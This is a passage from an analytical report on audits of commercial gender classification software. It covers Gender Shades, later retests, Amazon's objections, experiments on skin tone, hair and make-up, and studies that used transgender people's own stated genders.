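Precision was high for the label "woman" partly because the services used it too rarely. An online reanalysis, *22.2 Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?*, points out that the services labelled more people as men than there were men in the benchmark. Face++ labelled about 820 people as men, but there were only 704. It labelled about 450 as women, and 98.9% of these labels were correct, but it missed about 121 women. A shop that used it to count customers like these would have underestimated the number of women by a fifth.

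*My Kind of Woman* (2024), which tested three classifiers on faces grouped by attractiveness, also uses the unusual label "PPV" for recall. Anyone comparing such studies therefore needs to check the formulas as well as the column headings.

### Could the photographs explain the gap?

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Skin type and continent also almost coincided in the benchmark, with about 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people in the African parliaments. Poorer photographs could therefore have produced what looked like an effect of skin type.

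Buolamwini and Gebru tested this explanation on the South African portraits, which had high resolution, the most consistent pose and lighting, and the widest range of skin types. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| South African parliament | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
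| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

All of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women, and the other two services showed a similar pattern. Differences between the parliaments' photographs therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

The weak point of the South African sample is that only 91 of its 437 people were lighter-skinned, and 27 of those were women. A service with a true error rate of 10% for lighter-skinned women would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on 27 of them, so the size of the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women is uncertain. The gap itself is much harder to attribute to chance. Microsoft's service misclassified about 37 of the 181 South African women, all of them darker-skinned. If the errors had been unrelated to skin type, the probability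 of this would be about 0.1%.

The comparison does not rule out every problem with the photographs, because a camera set up for light skin can underexpose a darker face even in the same room under the same lights. Gender Shades therefore goes a little too far in concluding that image quality does not appear to confound its results. But poor exposure alone would not explain why Microsoft's service classified all 192 darker-skinned men correctly.

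*Gender Shades* is more cautious about the role of skin colour itself. It suggests that darker skin may often go together with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the companies' training data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites later experiments in which skin type by itself had a minimal effect.

The companies did not disclose their training data, but the thesis also tested a freely available classifier associated with the Adience collection. Its error rates were 36.8% for darker-skinned women, 31.3% for lighter-skinned women, 27.3% for darker-skinned men and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. Adience contains roughly equal numbers of lighter-skinned women and men, yet the classifier did far worse on the women. Buolamwini concluded that a group's representation in the training data may not be the only cause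 of errors.

### Limits of the audit

The audit measured whether the services' labels matched the annotators' perception of each politician's gender. Nobody asked the politicians how they identified. If the annotators and a service both misgendered someone, the audit would have counted the label as correct. The companies did not explain whether their labels referred to sex or gender identity, so the auditors had no official definition to test against.

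In the paper, Buolamwini and Gebru call the services' two categories a "reductionist" view of gender that does not reflect its complexity or address transgender identities. Their audit used the same categories, so it could reveal unequal performance within the two-category system but could not show how the services treated transgender people or non-binary people, whom later audits examined.

Official portraits are also easier to classify than most photographs. The politicians faced the camera with neutral or smiling expressions, and the auditors chose what they called an "optimistic" sample. They expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Members of parliament are not typical of the population, since they are all adults and may dress and style their hair more formally than other people. The paper does not break the results down by age,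 although NIST had found that errors increased sharply for older women. An age difference between the darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women could therefore have affected the comparison.

Some faces also seem to be missing from the results. The thesis gives Face++'s error rate for Rwandan women as 28.21%, or 11 out of 39, although the benchmark included 45. It describes such rates as applying to "detected" women, so the service apparently found no face in the other six portraits. Counting these as errors would raise the rate to about 38%. As in the NIST test, leaving out unanswered cases can make a service look more accurate than it is.

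None of the three services let the auditors adjust the threshold between the two gender labels to see how the errors changed. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. IBM also gave a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women.

The published figures do not show how much of each service's error gap came from its threshold, which makes the results harder to interpret, especially for Face++. It labelled about 121 women as men but only about 5 men as women, so a different threshold might have corrected many of the women's labels while mislabelling few more men. The same change would probably have been less effective for IBM, whose service already labelled 12.0% of darker-skinned men as women. Labelling more faces as women would have reduced the errors for darker-skinned women but increased them for darker-skinned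 men.

The figures describe the services as of spring 2017, and the companies released new versions before a retest in August 2018. The news coverage also went beyond the findings. One headline read "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", although the audit tested gender classification rather than face recognition and recorded skin type rather than race.

According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, no longer provides the portraits because European data protection law covers many of them. This limits other researchers' ability to repeat the original test. The organisation announced that it would instead release the services' original responses, which researchers could use to recheck the error rates and compare the three services' answers for the same person. Without the portraits, they would still have to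 rely on the original labels for gender and skin type.

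## Later audits, the companies' answers and the causes of the errors

The Gender Shades auditors sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in December 2017, about seven weeks before making them public. Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions of their services. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these versions on 21 August 2018 to measure the effect of publicly naming the companies. They used the same parliamentary portraits and counted errors in the same way, again leaving out faces that a service failed to detect.

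They also added Amazon, because police forces were using its Rekognition service, and Kairos, a small face recognition company, because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

### The August 2018 retest

All five services had their highest error rate for darker-skinned women, but the differences between companies were now very large. Some of the 2018 figures in this table are calculated from the reductions that Raji and Buolamwini reported.

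| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Microsoft's service mislabelled about 56 darker-skinned women in 2017 and only 4 in 2018. Amazon's mislabelled about 85 darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Those women accounted for more than three quarters of its errors.

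There is some direct evidence that the first audit caused the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. An IBM representative spoke of "a very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). The services also improved most for the group the audit had highlighted, whereas general progress in the software might have led to more even improvements.

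The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. Their error rates in 2018 resembled those of the three named companies in 2017, as we would expect if only the named companies had felt pressure to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on the benchmark in 2017, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, its service would have improved about as much as Microsoft's, even though no audit had named it.

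Kairos also knew about the audit, since its chief executive had written about it, but its service still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Megvii appeared to be the least responsive of the three named companies, though the auditors looked only at English-language statements and may have missed its response in China. Its error rate still fell the most, by 30.4 points. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of publicity from the other differences between them.

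It is also unclear whether the new versions were better in general or only on these portraits. The auditors had not given the benchmark to any company, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild it, and researchers at IBM built a close copy from images they accessed in January 2018. A company could therefore have tuned its software to the test. Raji and Buolamwini recommended further testing on a separate collection with a similar mix of people.

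### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results soon after they appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, argued in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the auditors had tested the wrong function, had not disclosed the confidence level they used, and had tested an old version of Rekognition.

The first objection was that gender classification, which AWS calls facial analysis, is separate from facial recognition and uses different technology and training data. Wood considered it a mistake to judge one by the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, likewise called the two "as different as apple trees and apple sauce". The auditors had left themselves open to this criticism by writing that they wanted to expose weaknesses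 in commercial "facial recognition products".

Buolamwini replied that all systems that analyse faces need testing for harmful bias (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). She later told a committee of the US House of Representatives that recognition is one of several face analysis tasks, and that lawmakers should not regulate it alone because software that estimates gender, age or skin type can also help to profile people (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*). This is a good reason to audit gender classifiers, but it doesn't address Amazon's objection.

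Later research found that errors in gender classification are related to errors in face recognition. Face recognition software can make a false match, which pairs photographs of two different people, or a false non-match, which fails to pair two photographs of the same person. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* examined whether images with a wrong gender label also caused recognition errors. According to *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), such images were more likely than others to be involved in a false non-match but less likely to be involved in a false match.

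Wood reported that Amazon Web Services had compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million images and found no false matches at a confidence level of 99%. He gave no figure for false non-matches, the errors found to be more common among images with a wrong gender label. A stricter confidence level reduces false matches but also rejects more true ones.

NIST's 2019 test of 189 recognition algorithms gave more direct evidence of bias in recognition than audits of gender classification could. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. This confirmed the auditors' suspicion of a wider problem.

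Wood's second objection concerned what he called the confidence threshold, the level of confidence below which a customer discards the software's answer. Raji and Buolamwini had applied no such threshold and had counted whichever gender label scored higher.

A minimum confidence level can change an error rate substantially without correcting any labels. Suppose that a service labels 80 of 100 women correctly, and that it is at least 99% confident in 70 of the correct labels and 3 of the wrong ones. Setting the minimum at 99% lowers the error rate from 20% to about 4% (3 out of 73) and leaves 27 women without a label.

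IBM tested the new version of its gender classifier on its own copy of the benchmark and announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% found in the retest. Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM had counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence. Both figures can be correct, but IBM's applies only to customers who discard all other answers.

It was also doubtful that customers followed the advice. Amazon told police to use a confidence threshold of at least 99% for face recognition, but Biometric Update reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, a Rekognition customer, had told Gizmodo it did not set or use a threshold. Wood himself wrote that a lower threshold was often suitable for searching a photo catalogue, the main use he gave for facial analysis.

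The last objection was partly justified. The auditors tested Rekognition in August 2018, and Amazon released what Wood called a significant set of improvements that November. When the results came out, they described the version customers had been using a few months earlier rather than the current one.

Wood reported that AWS had tested the newer version on more than 12,000 images, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy between the groups. A gap like the one in the retest would have been unmistakable with so many images. But he published neither the error rates nor the images, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the software had improved or the photographs were easier. He also said that AWS had been unable to reproduce the auditors' results and that the auditors had not accepted its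 offers to discuss them.

Twenty-six researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and former AWS principal scientist Anima Anandkumar, published a rebuttal of Amazon's response. They also called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

### Skin tone and image quality

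None of these tests showed why the services made so many mistakes on darker-skinned women. Skin tone, hairstyle, make-up, facial structure and the photographs themselves all differed between the groups, and an audit of ordinary portraits can't easily separate their effects. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to separate them in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* by altering or removing one feature at a time. They all worked at IBM Research, and Buolamwini advised them.

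They used 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments, whose subjects they had themselves labelled as dark-skinned or light-skinned. IBM's August 2018 classifier misclassified the gender of 17.5% of the dark-skinned women, close to the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found in the same month. Its error rates were 1.5% for light-skinned women, 0.7% for dark-skinned men and 0.5% for light-skinned men.

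To change only skin tone, the researchers separated each image into brightness and two measures of colour. They found that practically all the variation in skin tone across the portraits was in brightness, so they could make a face look lighter or darker by changing only its brightness.

The researchers changed the brightness of the skin in two ways. The simple method found the most common brightness among the skin pixels and shifted the brightness values by a fixed amount, but the results did not always look natural. The other method, optimal transport, changed the image as little as possible while making the full distribution of skin brightness match another person's. This looked more realistic but took up to a minute per image, so they used only ten target skin tones.

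IBM's service scored each face from 0 (certainly female) to 1 (certainly male), which made small effects visible as well as changed labels.

| Change | Method | Scores that moved by 0.1 or less | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 dark-skinned women, lightened | Simple shift | 86.6% | 5 corrected |
| 212 dark-skinned women, lightened | Optimal transport | 76.6% | 9 corrected |
| 296 light-skinned women, darkened | Simple shift | 96.3% | 0 became wrong |
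| 296 light-skinned women, darkened | Optimal transport | 92.1% | 2 became wrong |

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair for the whole group but slightly understates the effect on the dark-skinned women whom the service had mislabelled. Nine women are about a quarter of that subgroup, though only 4% of all the dark-skinned women. With optimal transport, the average change in score for dark-skinned women was also statistically distinguishable from zero, though small.

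Even so, correcting all nine would have reduced the error rate for dark-skinned women only from 17.5% to about 13%, still far above the 1.5% for light-skinned women. Many of the mislabelled women had a score above 0.9 for "male", and lightening their faces hardly changed it. Most of the gap must therefore come from something that tends to accompany darker skin. The researchers had hoped to build a classifier that ignores skin tone, but abandoned the idea because the good classifiers already nearly ignored it.

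Lightening a finished photograph cannot restore detail that the camera didn't record, so the experiment doesn't rule out poor exposure as a cause. The retest provides better evidence, because Microsoft's new version correctly classified almost all the darker-skinned women in the same set of portraits on which the old version had done poorly. Most of the photographs must have contained enough information for correct classification, even if their quality made the task harder for weaker software.

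### Hair length

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the dark-skinned women IBM's service misclassified as men had short hair. They labelled every woman in the collection as short-haired or long-haired and compared the service's accuracy on the two groups.

| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

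The service made more errors on women with short hair, in both the dark-skinned and light-skinned groups, and more of the dark-skinned women had short hair. But hair length cannot account for the whole gap, because the service was also less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned women with hair of the same length.

The table's percentages imply an overall accuracy of about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women. Both figures are a little below the accuracy that the researchers report elsewhere, so any estimate based on them is rough. If only 46% of the dark-skinned women had had short hair, the service's accuracy for them would have been about 84%. The difference in hair length would then explain around 4 points of the 15-point gap.

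The researchers also cropped the images to show only the face and trained new classifiers to work without hair. With features from an IBM system, accuracy was 66.3% for dark-skinned women and 80.6% for light-skinned women. With features from a more modern neural network, it was 82.5% and 97.6%, or 75.4% and 95.5% with a different setting. Even without hair, accuracy was 14 to 20 percentage points lower for dark-skinned women.

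This shows that a classifier can be unfair to dark-skinned women without using hair. IBM's original service may still have used hair, because the test with cropped images used other classifiers.

A later experiment did find an effect of hair length. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan and colleagues used an image generator to produce grids of artificial faces that varied in chosen attributes, such as skin tone along one side and hair length along the other. Human annotators described the faces, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the output of two gender classifiers. According to *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, hair length, age, facial hair and gender affected the classifiers' errors, but skin colour did not.

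The two results are compatible, because hair length can influence how software labels a person without being the main reason for the difference between two groups. Both studies also found that skin colour matters little, although one involved researchers from IBM and the other researchers from AWS, and both companies have a stake in the matter.

Liz O'Sullivan, an entrepreneur quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers propose problematic method of using synthetic faces to test algorithms*, criticized one team's use of artificial faces for testing. She acknowledged that the team had tried to be open about how it treated race and gender, but said the work felt "more like a dodge" than an attempt to deal with the underlying problems.

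### Make-up and facial structure

If neither skin tone nor hair length explains most of the gap, the cause may be the face itself. Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the smallest part of each image that was enough for a classifier to give the same label as the whole image. They could not look inside IBM's service, so they trained a simple neural network on about 163,000 pictures from CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs whose labels include "Male". The network's accuracy was 70.5% for dark-skinned women and 86.8% for light-skinned women.

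The parts of the face that were enough for classification were usually the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, and the nose and forehead for men. The women's lips appeared pink or red. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate women with the heavy make-up that celebrities wear in photographs, which fits the strong link in CelebA between the label "Wearing Lipstick" and not being labelled "Male". If so, a woman without visible make-up would lack one of the main signs the network relied on.

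They also pointed to earlier measurements showing that the average shape of the cheekbones and lips differs between women of European and African descent. Software trained mainly on the faces of women of European descent may do worse on women of African descent.

The evidence for these two explanations is weaker than the evidence against skin tone as a cause. The researchers did not add or remove make-up, or alter face shapes, to see whether the label changed. They identified features a network uses to classify women in general, which does not establish why it mislabels some of them. They also examined their own network rather than a commercial one.

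### Balanced training data

Facial structure and make-up would matter much less if the training data included enough women of every appearance. The companies cited their data when they explained their improvements, and IBM wrote that AI systems are only as effective as the data they learn from. But the companies did not disclose what data they had added or whether they had also changed the algorithms, so Raji and Buolamwini could not tell how much of the improvement came from new data.

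Researchers can test the idea by training the same classifier on different datasets. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) first examined five widely used face datasets. They measured how many of the expected groups each dataset contained and how evenly it covered them. To measure evenness, they divided the number of pictures in the smallest combination of age, race and gender by the number in the largest. A dataset with 10 pictures in its smallest group and 1,000 in its largest would score 0.01, and a perfectly even one would score 1.

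The researchers then combined the two best datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, added pictures from other collections to fill gaps, and selected from the result to make a more even dataset called BalancedFace. They describe it as balanced over 189 combinations of age, race and gender. With only two genders in the dataset, a complete set of combinations would be an even number, so the 189 must either include a third gender or leave something out. The researchers had planned an "other" gender but could not find enough data.

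They trained an identical classifier on each of the three datasets. These are the resulting error rates:

| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 45.0% | 35.0% | 27.9% |
| White women | 17.0% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Black men | 7.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| White men | 19.9% | 25.3% | 24.0% |

The gap between Black and white women was 28.0 points with UTKFace, 14.2 with FairFace and 6.4 with BalancedFace. Nearly all the improvement over FairFace came from fewer errors on Black women rather than more errors on white women.

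The comparison with UTKFace is less encouraging. Training on BalancedFace instead lowered the error rate for Black women by 17.1 points but raised it for Black men by 19.0. The classifier trained on UTKFace had labelled too many Black people as men. The one trained on BalancedFace divided its errors almost equally between Black women and men but did not make fewer overall. Changing the threshold for Black faces could have had a similar effect. BalancedFace did reduce the average error rate for Black people compared with FairFace, by 2.4 points.

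Differences between age groups remained larger than those between races. With BalancedFace, the classifier mislabelled 36.8% of women in their sixties, compared with 18.1% of women in their twenties and 14.5% of men in their sixties. It mislabelled 42.1% of women in their sixties with FairFace and 32.0% with UTKFace.

Bahiru and colleagues tested each classifier on a held-out 15% of its own dataset, so the test photographs differed. This is a serious weakness, because some of the apparent improvement could come from easier pictures of Black women in BalancedFace rather than from better training. Testing all three classifiers on the same photographs would have avoided this.

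All three classifiers were also far less accurate than good modern software, probably because the researchers trained only the last layers of a small, general-purpose network. A larger network trained on FairFace averaged 94.4% accuracy on images from outside that dataset in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020). The error rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing datasets but not for estimating how often a commercial service would be wrong.

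Balanced data may not be enough, even with better software. Bahiru and colleagues cite Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani as evidence that some types of neural network perform unequally after training on a balanced dataset. Even if a dataset has equal numbers of Black and white women, most of the women in one group may be young, wear makeup or have long hair. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore recommended including people from different professions, cultures and economic backgrounds as well as different ethnic groups.

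Collecting more faces also has a downside for the people in the pictures. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a database of a million images to make face analysis work better for more people. The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use.

### "Unhappy" women and other generated faces

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) looked at appearance more broadly in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. They generated 26,400 faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and submitted them to three freely available gender classifiers: InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace (trained on the dataset of the same name). Each prompt asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or white woman or man, usually with an adjective such as "happy", "unhappy", "intelligent" or "unintelligent". They cropped the pictures to the face.

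The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on faces from the older version, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Prompt | InsightFace | DeepFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no adjective | 87.5% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Women, no adjective | 80.9% | 51.1% | 96.8% |
| "Unhappy" women | 28.5% | 11.3% | 91.3% |

InsightFace was 84.8% accurate for "happy" women and DeepFace 68.7%. DeepFace labelled nearly nine out of ten "unhappy" women as men, and its accuracy of 11.3% for this group was much worse than guessing. Errors were also far more common for "unintelligent" women than for "intelligent" ones. For men, DeepFace was at least 98.5% accurate whatever the adjective.

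The errors persisted with images from the newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Accuracy on "unhappy" women fell to 12.3% for InsightFace and 9.7% for DeepFace. InsightFace correctly labelled only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women. However, DeepFace's accuracy on "unintelligent" women rose from 18.5% to 65.0%.

These results cannot be used as error rates for real unhappy women. The reference label was the word "woman" or "man" in the prompt, and Doh and colleagues did not ask people whether the pictures matched it. If the generator, when asked for a woman, drew a face that most viewers would take for a man's, the test still counted "man" as the classifier's mistake. FairFace labelled 91.3% of the older generator's "unhappy" women as women, which suggests that most of those faces contained usable signs of gender, but one classifier's output cannot replace a human check.

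The adjective also changed much more than the person's mood. The "unhappy" faces were the most caricatured, with exaggerated frowns in the older version. In the newer version, they also tended to look older and less groomed and to have no make-up. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of expression, age and make-up, although the pattern is what one would expect if classifiers rely on make-up to recognise women.

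Image generators also depict a narrow range of people. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two commercial generators for 3,200 pictures of "a person" and similar subjects, and more than 96% of the results showed white people. Even when Doh and colleagues specified race in their prompts, both versions of Stable Diffusion gave "Asian" people only East Asian features. A test on generated faces can therefore leave out large parts of the population even when its categories look balanced.

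The comparison between classifiers is more informative than the individual percentages because all three classified the same pictures. FairFace, trained on a dataset designed to balance race, gender and age, was much less affected by the adjectives than the other two. Balanced data may have helped, though the three models also differ in other ways.

The August 2018 retest of commercial services covered particular versions of the software, and some of the companies have since withdrawn gender classification. The 2025 Down syndrome test by Rondina and colleagues did not repeat the five-company comparison. The rates of 1.5% for Microsoft and 31.4% for Amazon may therefore no longer describe either company's software.

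## Audits that used people's own statements of their gender

Most of the audits described so far judged the software against someone else's impression of the pictured person's gender, so they could not measure how often it misgenders transgender people. A few audits have instead used people's own statements of their gender as the reference labels.

### Seven hashtags on Instagram

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker compared how ten commercial services presented gender, then tested some of the services on photographs that Instagram users had tagged with a gender. To choose the hashtags, they asked seven queer, transgender or non-binary contacts for words that people use to describe their gender. From the 24 words they received, they chose seven, favouring common hashtags and dropping those with several meanings, such as "queer". The seven were #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer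 and #agender. Agender people have no gender, and genderqueer is a broad term for people whose gender doesn't fit the usual two categories.

The researchers collected 350 photographs for each hashtag, 2,450 in all. They used Instagram's feed of recent posts because celebrities and influencers dominate the feed of popular ones. They kept only clear photographs of a single face with at least three quarters of it visible, and rejected heavily filtered pictures, so the conditions favoured the software.

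They then submitted the photographs to the gender classifiers of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. "Male" counted as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" for #woman and #transwoman. The table gives recall for each hashtag.

| Service | #man | #woman | #transman | #transwoman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.4% | 99.4% | 61.7% | 90.6% | 0% |
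| Clarifai | 98.3% | 95.1% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 0% |
| IBM | 97.4% | 98.6% | 71.4% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 99.4% | 100.0% | 72.8% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Average | 97.6% | 98.3% | 70.5% | 87.3% | 0% |

The researchers assigned the zeros in the last column rather than measuring them, because every service could return only one of two labels and they reasoned that neither could be correct for these three hashtags. They did not report how often the services labelled these 1,050 photographs male and how often female.

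All four services were less accurate for both trans hashtags than for #man and #woman. The paper's text names Microsoft's service as the most accurate for trans men, but its own table shows that Clarifai's was, at 76.0%. Clarifai's was also the least accurate for trans women. (The table has another slip: it lists 100 correct answers and no wrong ones for Microsoft under #woman, where there should be 350 answers.)

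Amazon and Clarifai had almost the same overall accuracy on the 1,400 photographs for which a correct answer was possible, with 185 and 186 errors respectively, but their errors were distributed differently. Amazon made 134 errors on trans men and 33 on trans women, while Clarifai made 84 and 79.

The average error rate for the two trans hashtags was about 21%, and only Amazon's error rate for trans men was above a third. CU Boulder's press release, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*, incorrectly put the error rate for transgender people at more than a third. It correctly reported that non-binary people were mislabelled every time, and added that when Scheuerman, a man with long hair, submitted his own picture, half of the services labelled him female.

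### Why trans men fared worse than trans women

Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the companies' training data contained a narrower range of men than of women. If so, the software would have learned to label only a narrow range of people male and many others female. They could not see the training data, but their results allow a partial check. If a service labels people female too often, it should also mislabel more photographs tagged #man than photographs tagged #woman.

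| | Amazon | IBM | Microsoft | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for trans women minus recall for trans men (points) | 28.9 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| #man photographs labelled female | 16 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| #woman photographs labelled male | 2 | 5 | 0 | 17 |

The three services that did much better on trans women than on trans men also mislabelled more men than women. Clarifai's service, which mislabelled more women than men, had almost no gap between the two trans groups. This pattern fits the explanation, although it is based on four services and small numbers of errors.

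It could equally be explained by a service that learned from photographs of a wide range of men but has a threshold that favours "female" in doubtful cases. Telling the two explanations apart would require the training data, or at least the scores for every photograph.

Results from the parliamentary portraits are also evidence against these services having a narrow category of men in general. In August 2018, Amazon's service labelled nearly a third of the darker-skinned women in that collection as men and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Amazon had since updated its software, which may explain some of the difference. The photographs were also very different, since people often dress and wear makeup for Instagram in ways that a member of parliament would not for an official portrait.

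The gap may also come from how the people in the photographs looked. The researchers acknowledge that the trans women in their sample may have looked more conventional. A trans man who has not taken testosterone may look much as he did before he came out, while a trans woman can use make-up, which classifiers seem to associate strongly with women. But the study did not compare the groups' use of hormones or make-up. Microsoft's labelling software described a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick as a "woman", which fits this explanation, but Microsoft's gender classifier also mislabelled a trans man with a beard.

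The 87.3% average from Instagram can't serve as a general figure for trans women, because results depend heavily on who is in the sample. The review *Facial Feminization Surgery* reports that neural networks misclassified trans women about half the time in photographs taken before surgery to make their faces look more feminine. The networks labelled 97% of the photographs taken after surgery as female, about the same rate as for cisgender women.

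Surgeons use the software's labels to measure how well an operation has worked. For example, in a conference abstract with the same main title as the review, Choe, Bregman and colleagues (2023) described comparing 12 procedures or regions of the face in 303 patients, using four neural networks and the public's opinion. Scheuerman and colleagues instead tested the software itself, by checking its labels against people's own.

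### Captions and free-form labels

The researchers also examined 100 posts for each hashtag by hand, this time including the free-form labels from Google's service. Labels for women were often gendered versions of neutral words, such as "actress" and "starlet". The only comparable labels they found for men were "muscle man" and "male person", both from IBM. The labels could be inconsistent even when the classifier was right. Microsoft's service correctly classified a muscular trans man with glasses as male but labeled the same photograph both "man" and "woman".

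Many people had written about their gender in the caption, so the researchers could compare the software's output with these statements as well as with hashtags. One genderqueer person asked readers not to use "girl" or "she", and all four services classified the person as female. Amazon's service classified an agender person wearing a "not cis" T-shirt as female, and the other three classified the same person as male.

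A trans woman complained that a shop had addressed her as "sir" after she had spent an hour getting ready. Three of the four services also labelled her male. Another trans woman wrote that she was having a hard day because of dysphoria, which is distress about one's gendered body or how others treat it. The services gave her photograph labels such as "lady" and "girl", which Scheuerman and colleagues think might have been affirming. The researchers inferred these effects from captions and did not show the results to the people in the photographs.

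### Hashtags as reference labels

A hashtag is closer to a person's own view of their gender than an annotator's guess is, but it is not the same as asking them. The selection rules did not require the person in the photograph to be the account holder. Instagram had more than 41 million posts tagged #woman, and photographers and shops can use the tag too. This is probably less of a problem for the trans hashtags, which many people used to write about their own lives.

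The groups also overlapped. Many posts had two or more of the seven hashtags, and the researchers did not assume that the people tagged #man and #woman were cisgender. If 5% of the #man photographs showed trans men, and the services were as accurate for them as for the #transman photographs, recall for the other men would be about 99.0% instead of 97.6%. This kind of overlap therefore makes the difference between cisgender and trans men look slightly too small.

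The study counted "male" as correct for everyone tagged #transman and "female" as correct for everyone tagged #transwoman, although a person who uses #transman may also be non-binary and some trans women do not call themselves simply women.

Tagging a photograph #transman tells strangers that the man in it is transgender. Men who transitioned long ago and whom everyone sees as men may have little reason to do this, so the study may underrepresent them. Software would probably label them correctly more often, in which case the study overstates the error rate for trans men as a whole.

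Wrong hashtags alone could hardly explain the average recall of 70.5% for trans men. If the services were as accurate for trans men as for the people tagged #man, more than a quarter of the #transman photographs would have to show women to lower recall that far. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because 350 photographs give a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not break down their results by skin type, which is a more serious limitation. Earlier audits had found most of the errors among darker-skinned women, so the figure for darker-skinned trans women could be much lower than the 87.3% average for trans women overall. Differences in skin type between the people who used each hashtag could also explain some of the differences in results between hashtags.

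### Two datasets of transgender people

Nobody can now add that breakdown, because Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed the photographs and posts when they had finished. They wanted to protect the users' identities and prevent anyone from using the pictures for harmful research. For the same reasons, they paraphrased the captions they discussed, illustrated the paper with stock photographs and did not store usernames. They also refused to test services such as Face++, which reserved the right to use submitted photographs for its own research.

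As a result, other researchers can't check the hashtags or run newer software on the same pictures, as the Gender Shades auditors did with the parliamentary portraits. The Instagram users had not volunteered for the study. The researchers relied on public posts and judged that, with their precautions, the benefits outweighed the risks.

The history of an earlier dataset makes their caution easier to understand. The HRT Transgender Dataset, which became available in 2013, came from the YouTube videos of 38 transgender people who had recorded how their faces changed during hormone replacement therapy (HRT). People often share such videos to inform others who are considering the treatment, but Karl Ricanek, who led the project at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, wanted to use them to help face recognition software match a person's face before and after hormones.

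According to The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017), the idea came from a time-lapse video that a student showed the researcher. Vice's *Facial recognition researcher left a trans database exposed for years* quotes him as saying, "No face recognition system would ever make that match." He justified the work by saying that terrorists might take hormones to cross borders undetected.

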